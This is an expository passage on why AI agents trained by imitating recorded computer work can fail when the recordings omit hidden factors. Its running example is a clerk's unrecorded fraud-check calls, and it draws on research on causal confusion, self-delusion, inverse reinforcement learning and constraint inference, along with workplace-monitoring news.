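These two tasks conflict. To recover *k*, a learner can use the history of the case, because a run of high margins suggests that the holidays have begun. But recent costs have also affected recent prices and sales, so a learner that predicts the recorded price from that history will treat movements in cost as if the staff had chosen them. Shao and colleagues therefore separate the two influences by using the history from before the present disturbance began.

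Shao and colleagues tested the distinction in a simulation of ticket pricing and on simulated walking robots. The expert controlling the robots knew a changing target speed that the data omitted, and wind-like disturbances affected the robots' movements. A method that used the history but ignored the disturbance did about as badly as plain behavioural cloning, and in the ticket simulation both scored close to a random policy. A method that handled only the disturbance did better but still fell well short of the expert. The method that handled both came closest to the expert, although its advantage in the ticket simulation almost disappeared when the disturbance lasted 20 steps. The researchers built both kinds of confounder into these simulations, so the results support using two remedies but don't show how often real records need them.

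The supplier's answer on the phone is expert-observable, since the clerk hears it and acts on it. But the history would be of little use to the agent, because one genuine letter is little evidence about whether the next is a fraud, and the clerk's earlier clicks do not reveal what this supplier told her. History is more useful when the hidden factor persists, as with a holiday season that lasts for weeks or the hidden demand in the ticket simulation, which changed gradually over about 30 steps.

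Backups that the user doesn't know about are not confounders, because they change what happens after she deletes a file but don't influence her decision to delete it. The record may even be an accurate guide to the results of deleting files, as long as the backups continue. A method that corrects for hidden confounders would have nothing to correct, and the agent would still do harm if it worked on a machine without backups.

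### What recordings of computer work contain

Computer-using agents are programs that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The people they learn from also use clicks and keystrokes, which developers can record in great detail.

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that runs in the background on a person's own computer and records video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the software's own description of the buttons and text on display. They used it to collect 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps, from people who had signed consent forms and described the goal of each task.

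Some of this detail never reaches the agent. One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, so Wang and colleagues merge them into a few larger actions, keeping only the start and end of each mouse movement, and pair each action with a screenshot from just before it. A language model then checks each step, partly by comparing the screen before and after it, and training ignores the steps that the model marks as incorrect or redundant. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it could also remove safety checks. If a user opens an old letter to compare account numbers, finds that they match and closes it again, her work hasn't changed, so the model might mark those steps as redundant.

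*CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the largest open collection of continuous video. The collection contains about 55 hours of people performing some 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, recorded at 30 frames a second, with the time of every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond. The paper says that "every action is logged", which is true of mouse and keyboard actions. The tasks average about 20 seconds each, too short to include a call to a supplier or a check the next morning. The participants were also demonstrating work rather than doing their jobs. Someone who shows how to enter a payment in accounting software may have no real supplier to phone and no money to lose.

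Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that raw recordings show what a user did but not why, so they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a commentary on each step, including an average of 194 words of reasoning. Wang and colleagues had used an earlier Claude model similarly. When they trained a model on recorded situations and actions alone, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop software. Their best model, which also trained on the written reasoning, completed 45.0% of the tasks in a revised version of the test. That model was also much larger and had other improvements, so the reasoning does not account for the whole difference.

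A commentary can help an agent finish tasks without giving the user's real reasons. The language model has to explain each click from the goal, the screen and the preceding steps. If the clerk paid an invoice because the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone, the model might write that she paid because the amount matched the order. The agent would then learn from a plausible reason that omits the one check that guarded against fraud.

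Employers could record people doing their real jobs, with real money at stake. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, describes a tool for recording Meta employees' use of work-related applications and websites. Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus, and clicks and screenshots are well suited to teaching that. But its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also described a more ambitious aim, in which agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and improve. The tool could capture an employee's correction on the screen, but not an intervention made by walking over to a colleague's desk.

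The programme's recordings also had deliberate gaps. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content but did not specify what they excluded. After employees objected, it let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Business Standard explained that the pauses were for sensitive tasks. The pauses are a reasonable protection for employees, but people may take particular care with passwords, personal documents and card details, and an agent trained on the remaining recordings would have few examples of that care. Meta has not explained how it used the data, so whether any agent was trained on them is unknown.

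Finished work leaves out even more. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing confidential material. A spreadsheet may show the correct total, but not that its author checked it against the bank statement or that a colleague caught an error in the first draft.

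### Whether to record more

More recording would close some of these gaps. If the firm moved the clerk's calls to her computer and gave the agent the recordings, the agent could learn that a call comes before every payment to a new account. Employers already record calls for other purposes. *O nouă formă de supraveghere la locul de muncă* (Dumitrescu, 2026), citing *The Guardian*, describes a system at the British company Co-op that records some employees' calls with people asking about wills and inheritance, analyses them and scores the employee. One employee called it "oppressive and dystopian", but the company rejected the criticism.

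Each extension of the record still leaves something out. After the firm records the calls, the clerk may still ask a colleague across the room. A microphone at her desk would catch that, but not what she remembers from last year. She could explain her thinking aloud, but people do not always know why something looks wrong to them. To capture the protection that other people provide, the firm would need to record the IT department, the bank and anyone else who might catch a mistake. The firm also could not tell from the recordings when it had captured everything, because they would look the same whether a step went unrecorded or never happened.

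Each extension intrudes further on privacy. More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard, and some feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. The data that leaked inside the company included private conversations. Meta has said taking part will be optional if the programme returns. Recordings of calls would also include suppliers and customers, who may not want to train the firm's software.

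Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that three American universities investigated common workplace monitoring programs. Some of the programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

Monitoring can also change the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn from. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. Her work included reviewing medical histories and adjusting medicines, often with an interpreter. A count of appointments captures little of that care, and pressure to shorten appointments could reduce it. An agent that learned from her afterwards would learn from hurried work.

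Legal limits on what employers may record vary by place. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* notes that American companies generally have broad authority to monitor staff if they give notice. Valerio De Stefano, a legal scholar at York University, thinks a programme like Meta's would probably breach data protection law in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. California adopted a package of workplace monitoring laws at the end of September 2026, which Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) calls the first real limits on AI monitoring of employees. Dumitrescu reports that the laws cover systems that track where employees go and how long they stay in certain places, including toilets. There are good reasons for such laws, and developers should expect incomplete records.

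Some gaps can be filled without more surveillance. A list of the clerk's account permissions would show whether she could have frozen a supplier, and the IT department can say which machines it backs up. Timing may also give a clue. If she spends 20 seconds on an ordinary invoice and four minutes on each one with new bank details, she is probably doing something that the record omits. But the pause is useful only if the recording preserves it and somebody looks for it, and the firm would still have to ask her what she was doing.

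## How an unrecorded action becomes a dangerous rule

Suppose the firm never asks the clerk about her long pauses and trains the agent on the 1,000 invoices and her clicks, and that the fraudsters' letters are so good that nothing in the record distinguishes the 40 frauds from the 960 genuine invoices. (If some frauds had visible flaws, the agent could learn to reject those, and the calculation would apply to the rest.) The agent then faces the same situation every time, and the clerk pays in 96% of cases.

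Under the most-common rule, the agent pays all 1,000 invoices, including the 40 frauds. Under the matching rule, it pays each invoice with probability 96%, whether or not the invoice is genuine. On average, it pays about 38 of the frauds (0.96 × 40) and rejects about 38 of the genuine invoices (0.04 × 960).

| | Clerk | Most-common rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds paid, out of 40 | 0 | 40 | about 38 |
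| Genuine invoices rejected, out of 960 | 0 | 0 | about 38 |
| Agreement with the clerk's clicks | 100% | 96% | about 92% |

With a 5% threshold, the agent may take only actions that the clerk takes at least 5% of the time. She rejects only 4% of invoices, so the agent can never reject one. The ever-done rule permits any action she has ever taken, so the agent may either pay or reject, and if it earns a higher score for clearing invoices, it will pay them all. The clerk pays only when the supplier has confirmed the change of bank, but the agent sees only her clicks, so it learns to pay whether or not the supplier has confirmed.

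### Why tests and more data do not help

Developers often test a cloned agent on a held-back part of the record, checking how often it chooses what the user chose. An agent that follows the most-common rule would score about 96%, the highest expected score for any agent with the same information. The matching rule scores lower, although it pays slightly fewer fraudulent invoices. An agent that rejected every invoice would be useless but would lose nothing to fraud, and it would score 4%.

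With more data of the same kind, the agent becomes more certain that the clerk pays 96% of invoices, but it learns nothing about which 4% she rejects. The firm can estimate her payment rate to within about 1.2 percentage points from 1,000 invoices, and to within about 0.12 points from 100,000.

The harm grows if fraud becomes more common, which is likely once fraudsters find that their letters work. Suppose 200 of the next 1,000 invoices are fraudulent. The clerk would still pay none of them, because her calls would catch them. The most-common rule would pay all 200, and the matching rule, which still pays 96% of invoices, would pay 192. If the firm retrained the agent on the clerk's new clicks, the most-common rule would still pay all 200. The matching rule would pay 160 of the frauds and reject 160 genuine invoices.

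### Seeing a payment and making one

Adding the results to the record would not help either. If the firm also told the agent whether each payment reached the right supplier, the record would show 960 payments and no losses. By the earlier rule of thumb, that suggests a risk of at most about 3/960, or 0.3% per payment, but the risk is 4% when the agent makes the payments.

Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is about payments that somebody *saw* the clerk make. The second is about what happens if somebody *makes* a payment regardless of what the supplier would have said. Statisticians write the second kind of probability with the word "do":

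P(loss | pay) = 0, but P(loss | do(pay)) = 0.04.

Each probability is a weighted average over genuine and fraudulent invoices. Paying a genuine invoice never leads to a loss, and paying a fraudulent one always does. Among the invoices that the clerk paid, 100% were genuine, so the average is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Among the invoices that arrive, 96% are genuine, so the average is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. Only the weights differ, because the clerk's calls screened out the fraudulent invoices before she clicked, and nobody does this for the agent.

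The third premise of the argument for safety was that the same recorded action has the same consequences whoever takes it. This is false for the clerk's "pay" button. The premise becomes true if we describe her action more fully, as phoning the supplier, hearing a confirmation and then paying, because that would be just as safe if the agent did it. But then the second premise is false, because the agent has no phone and does not do what the clerk does. The argument seems to work only if "what the user does" means her clicks in the second premise and her whole behaviour in the third.

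The third premise is true of much ordinary work. If a user ends her emails with "Kind regards" out of habit, her clients will react the same way when the agent types it. The premise fails when a hidden confounder affects both the user's choice and its result.

### The pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical study came close to acting on such a rule. They were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients were in most danger, so that a hospital could admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics and instructions to call if they did not improve. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the study, recalls in a talk (Caruana, 2017) that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The team nevertheless decided that the networks were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

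The warning had come from another program in the comparison, which produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The rule looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it reflected a real pattern in the data. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The care lowered their chance of dying, but the program did not represent that care, so it linked the good results to the asthma.

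Some invented numbers show what could have followed. Suppose 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of the asthmatics among them do, because they receive intensive care. Without that care, if the hospital sent them home, 20% would die. A program that learned from the records would correctly predict a 5% death rate for asthmatics and class them as low-risk. If the hospital then sent them home, they would lose the treatment that had made the prediction true, and their death rate would rise to 20%.

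The researchers caught the asthma rule because one program happened to output it in words. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand. It uses generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient, so a doctor can look at the contribution of asthma and change it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS summary of a later talk, reports that one of these models had also learned that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowered the risk. Caruana's team believes that the neural network of the 1990s had learned the same things without anyone noticing.

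A readable model therefore protects people only if its reader knows something the data omit. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous, but an auditor who read the rule "pay invoices with new bank details" would object only if she knew about the calls or had thought about this kind of fraud. Correcting a rule also does not supply the missing facts. A doctor can delete the credit the model gives for asthma, but if every asthmatic in the data received intensive care, the data cannot show how many would have died without it.

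### How an action differs from a prediction

The asthma rule is sound when people use it only to predict, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to change the care asthmatics receive. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they now receive, which the model predicts well.

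A similar model of the clerk could be useful to the firm. If it predicts that she will pay 96% of next month's invoices, the firm can set aside the right amount of cash. The prediction doesn't change her work, so she keeps making her calls, but the calls stop when the firm gives her job to the agent.

A doctor can usually also refuse to act on a medical prediction. If an asthmatic who is struggling to breathe is labelled "low risk", the doctor can admit the patient anyway. The agent's output, by contrast, is the payment itself, and the money may be gone before anyone looks at it.

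An agent that acts also produces new data, and it can misread its own actions as if they were the user's.

### Taking its own payment as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake *self-delusion*. They study sequence models, programs that learn to predict the next item in a series, as language models do with words. A sequence model that has learned to predict an expert's next action can also act, by choosing an action according to its prediction. The mistake occurs when the model adds that action to the history and makes its next prediction.

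Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model watches many rounds without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are right. Now the model itself picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2, but the correct probability is 50%. In symbols, P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

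The clerk's agent can make the same error. In the record, every payment follows a call in which the supplier confirmed the new account. The agent can learn that paid invoices are genuine without knowing about the calls. If it then treats its own click as one of the clerk's, its estimate of the chance of fraud falls from 4% to zero, even though no one has called the supplier. Suppose the firm reviews any payment for which the agent estimates more than a 1% chance of fraud. It would review none of the agent's payments, although with correct estimates it would review them all.

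Repeated choices make the delusion worse. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts by assigning each lever a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats the pull as its own choice, the loss counts as evidence against lever 3, and that lever's probability falls to about 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert's apparent choice is stronger evidence for lever 3 than the loss is against it.

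Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each version. The deluded model settled on the best lever in one run and mostly pulled a wrong lever in the other two. In one of those, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won 5 times. The corrected model tried more levers early and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the effect, but the change in belief follows directly from the probabilities.

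They find the same problem in conversation. If a language model guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the guess becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next sentence, and it may treat the guess as evidence about the menu. How much this matters depends on what else the model can observe. If the user's messages make the menu clear, the difference between the two calculations is small.

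More recordings do not prevent self-delusion. To train a model properly, the developers let it act and then have the expert say what she would have done at that point. A recording cannot provide this, because once the model chooses differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The developers cannot switch to another recording that begins with the model's choice, because the prize may have been in the other box when that recording was made. Ortega and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the data contained every possible sequence. In 2021 they considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

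Correcting the delusion also leaves the clerk's agent with its original problem. Ortega and colleagues treat self-delusion as separate from the errors caused by confounded observations. An agent with no memory can't delude itself by drawing conclusions from its earlier clicks, but it will still pay the 40 fraudulent invoices. The corrected lever-puller can find the best lever by learning from the results of its actions, but the clerk's agent would have to lose money to learn that an invoice was fraudulent.

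### When imitation is possible despite hidden factors

A hidden factor makes imitation fail only in some cases, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out exactly which. The paper assumes the designer can draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means the first influences the second. The diagram also marks which factors the learner can see. The result that matters, such as whether money was lost, may be hidden.

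They call the demonstrator's performance *imitable* if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy π that produces the same distribution of results *y* as the demonstrator:

P(*y* | do(π)) = P(*y*).

This must hold in every possible world that fits the diagram. A policy that happens to work in some of them does not count.

To test a single decision, the designer first deletes every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the result must come from something that influenced both. The designer then looks for a set of factors that the agent can observe when it acts and that blocks all of these connections. If such a set exists, the agent can match the demonstrator's results by copying how often she takes each action given those factors. Otherwise, the performance is not imitable. Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is necessary and sufficient.

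For the clerk, the remaining connection runs from her click back to the supplier's answer, then back to whether the invoice is genuine, and from there to the loss. The invoice does not block this connection, so her performance is not imitable. The supplier's answer would block it, but the agent must have that answer when it decides. Recordings of the clerk's old calls would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to keep calling suppliers after the agent took over.

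The test also shows which omissions are harmless. The clerk's hunger might influence her clicks by determining which invoices she pays before lunch and which she pays after. The agent does not need to know about her hunger as long as the time of day makes no difference to the result. Ordinary behavioural cloning is safe in this sense when the learner sees everything the demonstrator's action depended on and no hidden factor influences both that action and something else in the diagram.

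*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a driving example in which one missing camera can prevent a learner from matching a human driver. The driver hears the horns of nearby cars and always responds correctly, so she scores 1. The learner has cameras but no microphone. Whether a horn sounds depends on the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each of which has two equally likely states. With cameras facing all three ways, the learner can work out when a horn would have sounded and also scores 1. Without the side camera, a horn is equally likely to have sounded or not, whatever the learner sees in front and behind, so every policy averages 0.5.

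The same score of 0.5 appears in an example by Zhang and colleagues, in which drones film a motorway from above and miss the tail lights that drivers respond to. They chose the probabilities in both cases so that what the learner can still see gives it no useful information. Gaps in real data will often leave some useful information, and an agent that pays every invoice is right 96% of the time. But that high average is little comfort, because each of the remaining 4% is an invoice it should not have paid.

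Tasks with several decisions can be easier or harder than the single decisions suggest. A later step can make an earlier mistake harmless. For example, if the agent's click only queues a payment, and the decision to release it the next day depends entirely on a recorded report from the bank, it does not matter that the agent cannot copy the clerk's first click. Kumor and colleagues also construct a task in which the learner sees everything the demonstrator uses for her second action, yet scores 0.5 on average while she scores 1. Her second action suited her first only because both depended on the same hidden factor, and the learner could not use that factor when choosing its first action.

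Zhang and colleagues show that when the diagram fails the test, the actual probabilities in the data can sometimes still make imitation possible. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out that somebody has to supply the diagram, which is the more serious limitation for safety. A firm that doesn't know about the calls will leave them out, and might conclude that the clerk is safe to imitate.

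### When extra information makes the agent worse

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving the learner everything the designers can record may make it perform worse. Their illustration is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's behaviour very well. When the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A program that cannot see the dashboard has to learn when to brake from the pedestrians in the road.

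They tested the effect on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the learner's input included the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. The other version left it out. Both versions used the same demonstrations and neural network design.

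All the programs predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on examples held back from training. But when they acted for themselves, the programs that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, seeing the previous action improved the program's predictions but lowered its score.

de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment by a different team, in which programs learned to drive in the realistic city of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One program could see the car's recent path and the other could not.

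| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The program with more information predicted better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision figures vary a lot, but they show the same pattern as the other driving results and the five simulated tasks.

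The invoice agent could fail this way too. Suppose the accounts software displays "payment in progress" as soon as the clerk clicks "pay", and the recorder takes its screenshot a moment too late. The agent could learn to pay whenever it sees that message, and would then agree with the clerk on all 1,000 invoices. In real use, the message would not appear until somebody clicked "pay", so the agent would pay nothing. A perfect score should make the developers suspicious, because an agent that sees only the invoices cannot be expected to beat 96%.

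De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the demonstrator responds to. With *n* inputs, there are 2^*n* possible sets, which is over a billion for the 30 features they extracted from Pong. They therefore trained a single network that can act on any set, tried different sets and used the results to estimate which inputs belonged. On the hill and hopping tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. They also tried asking the demonstrator about selected situations, which worked on those two tasks but not on the Atari games. Pfrommer and colleagues propose identifying misleading inputs by varying how each demonstration starts, which requires no trial runs or questions to the demonstrator.

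Trial runs do little harm in Pong, but in accounts work each one could send money to a fraudster. These methods also deal with misleading information that the learner can see, which Pfrommer and colleagues distinguish from the case of a driver who hears honking that the learner cannot hear. Choosing among the recorded inputs cannot recover information from a phone call that was never recorded.

### Inferring the hidden factor from history

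Shao and colleagues model a recorded action as the expert's choice plus an unseen disturbance. Their method, which they tested on ticket prices and walking robots, also requires the disturbance to average zero and last a limited number of steps, *m*, so that today's disturbance is unrelated to whatever happened *m* steps ago.

Let *a*ₜ be the recorded action at step *t*, *h*ₜ the history up to that step, and π(*h*ₜ) the action that the learner's policy would choose. The method looks for a policy that satisfies

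E[*a*ₜ − π(*h*ₜ) | *h*ₜ₋ₘ] = 0.

Among cases with the same history up to *m* steps ago, the policy's actions should equal the recorded ones on average. The older history cannot predict the present disturbance, so the disturbance averages out, leaving the expert's own choice. In practice, the program first learns to generate likely recent events and actions from the older history. It then trains the policy on those generated events instead of the real ones, which the disturbance has affected.

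Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner's total score over *T* steps can fall below the expert's:

*T*²(*c*ε*ν* + 2δ).

Here ε is the training error, *ν* is larger when the older history predicts the present poorly, and *c* depends on the disturbance. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ. If each step scores between 0 and 1 point, the shortfall can never exceed *T*, so the limit is informative only if δ is below 1/(2*T*). For the 500-step tasks in the experiments, that threshold is 0.001.

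The method also needs the value of *m*, or at least an estimate that is not too low, and the designer generally cannot confirm it from the data. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses. They trained the program on 40 recordings of 500 steps each, with disturbances that actually lasted 10 steps, and scored it on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the undisturbed expert gets 1. With the correct *m*, the program scored 0.62 at pricing tickets and 0.72 at controlling a running robot. With *m* set to 6, it scored 0.39 and 0.69. At 5, the robot's score fell to 0.35, and at 1 both scores were below 0.1. A designer can guess high to be safe, but the program then relies on older history, which is less informative about the present.

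This method is useful when a hidden factor changes slowly and the designer understands the disturbances well. Shao and colleagues do not recommend it for every setting. In healthcare, for example, they say hidden factors usually act in more complicated ways than simple addition. The method does not suit the clerk's work either, because her decision is a yes or a no, so a disturbance cannot be added to it, and past invoices are almost no help in predicting the next supplier's answer.

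## Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

A program could try to infer the rule behind the clerk's clicks instead of copying them. If it inferred that she wants to avoid paying fraudsters, or that she never pays into a new account without confirmation, it might act safely even where it cannot copy her. Some researchers try to infer a user's goals from her behaviour. Others take the goal as given and infer the limits she keeps to while pursuing it.

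### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning rates each possible goal by how well it explains what the user did. In the Bayesian form that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the learner starts with a probability for each reward function *R* and updates it using the recorded actions:

P(*R* | data) ∝ P(*R*) × ∏ P(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *R*).

The last term is the probability that someone with the goal *R* would take the recorded action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ. Learners usually assume that people choose the best action for their goal most of the time, with some random mistakes.

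A driver may brake for pedestrians because she cares about them or because she fears a fine, and watching her helps a learner tell which only in situations where the two motives would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a caring driver brakes 99% of the time on every road, while a driver who fears fines brakes 99% of the time near police cameras and 50% elsewhere. If the learner starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%, seeing her brake five times near cameras doesn't change that. Seeing her brake five times on roads without cameras raises the probability that she cares to about 97%.

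Situations that reveal a person's motives can be very rare. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person does 99 days of boring work for a goal on day 100, and only the last day shows whether they enjoy the work or are working towards the goal.

The Bayesian formula is better than a count of correct days because it heavily penalises a confident mistake. Suppose the "enjoys boring work" explanation gives boring work a 99% probability every day. Its likelihood over the 100 days is 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.004. If the explanation based on her goal gives each day's actual action a 98% probability, its likelihood is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, 36 times higher. The enjoyment explanation would have the higher likelihood if the goal explanation averaged less than about 94.6% per day, or if the recording stopped on day 99 (0.37 against 0.14). An agent that took over her work with the wrong explanation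 would continue the boring task on day 100.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the goal and focusing on getting those right. This requires knowing in advance that day 100 matters.

Another simulation gives the learner a wrong model of how people pursue goals. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last. The learner assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, because delay adds a small cost and brings no benefit. After six days of waiting, the learner is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes her behaviour to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second learner, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate effort,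 never becomes confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her.

### How small errors change the inferred goal

The usual assumptions about how people choose are wrong in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how far such errors can distort the inferred goal. One common assumption they study is Boltzmann rationality, under which

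P(*a* | *s*) ∝ e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *Q* is the total future reward the person can expect after the action, and β measures how consistently she chooses the better option.

Skalse and Abate compare two goals using a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the goals rank every possible policy in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of goals are about 0.5 apart, so a learner that infers a goal 0.5 away from the true one may have learned almost nothing about it.

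A wrong value of β does no harm by this measure. But even the smallest error in the discount rate, which determines how much less later rewards count, can put the inferred goal about 0.5 from the true one. The same is true of errors about what the user's actions lead to. Both results hold under a very wide range of assumptions about human choice.

Small errors in observing the user's behaviour can be even worse, because they can lead to almost the opposite goal. For example, a person who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time appears to prefer tea, while one who chooses it 49.9% of the time appears to prefer coffee. Mistaking one for the other would hardly matter, since both are almost indifferent, but the distance ignores the strength of a preference.

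Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, so a learner fails their test if it could confuse a single pair of goals, even if it would do well on most goals. They accept that a designer might avoid some of the results by ruling out implausible goals, provided the true goal isn't ruled out too. A designer who relies on inferred goals for safety therefore needs some other reason to think they are right, although the results don't show that such goals are usually wrong.

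A learner that does not know about the clerk's calls is wrong about what her payments lead to, so Skalse and Abate's result applies to it. Suppose it knows from fraud statistics that 4% of these invoices are fraudulent, and sees her pay nearly all of them. Let a genuine payment be worth 1 point, a rejection 0 points, and a payment to a fraudster −*L* points. Without a call, paying is worthwhile only if 0.96 − 0.04*L* is above zero, so *L* must be below 24. The learner concludes that she would accept one fraud for every 24 genuine payments, when in fact she minds fraud enough to phone every supplier.

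### Inferring limits from what users avoid

The learner has less to infer if the designer supplies the goal. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraint inference as taking the reward as given and recovering only the constraints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is often easy to write down, but the things to avoid are much harder to list.

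They illustrate the idea with two bridges. The lower one is on the shortest route to a goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The training simulator has no lion, so an agent that learns there to reach the goal quickly takes the lower bridge. A human expert takes the upper one. Since the expert gives up reward by taking the longer route, a learner can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

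Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Let *D* be the set of demonstrations and *C* a set of forbidden situations and actions. For a world in which actions have predictable results, the probability of the demonstrations is

P(*D* | *C*) = ∏ e^(*R*(ξ)) *I*(ξ, *C*) / *Z*(*C*),

with the product running over every demonstration ξ. *R*(ξ) is the total reward of the demonstration, and *I*(ξ, *C*) is 1 if it obeys the constraints and 0 if it breaks any of them. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^(*R*) over all the routes that the constraints allow. The learner chooses the *C* that makes this probability as high as possible. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so it can only do this by making *Z*(*C*) smaller. It therefore forbids the routes that the user would have been most likely to take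 but never did.

A small example is a floor with two rows of three tiles. A person walks from the bottom left tile to the bottom right one, moving up, down or right, and never steps on the same tile twice. The person loses 1 point for each step. There are four possible routes, and the person takes the one along the top row in all ten of ten walks. The table gives the probability of each route on a single walk.

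| Route | Steps | No constraint | Never move right from the start | Never use the bottom middle tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Up, right, right, down | 4 | 9.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Right, up, right, down | 4 | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Up, right, down, right | 4 | 9.6% | 50% | 0% |

If the person has no constraint, the probability that she walks along the top ten times out of ten is 0.096^10, or about 7 in 100 billion. If she may not move right from the start, the probability is 1 in 1,024. If she may not use the bottom middle tile, the probability is 1, so the learner infers that this tile is forbidden. The learner would infer the same constraint from a single walk along the top, although a person with no constraint would take that route about one time in ten.

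Constraint inference is prone to forbidding too much. A learner free to choose any constraints would forbid everything missing from the demonstrations, as Scobee and Sastry point out. A designer can give the learner a short list of plausible constraints or penalise each constraint the learner adds, an option that *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour. They stop when another constraint would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations, as measured by KL divergence.

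In a test on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, the method found constraints on a square, a direction of movement and a type of terrain, all of them real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom right corner would move that way anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the inferred constraints fitted the data well but many were false.

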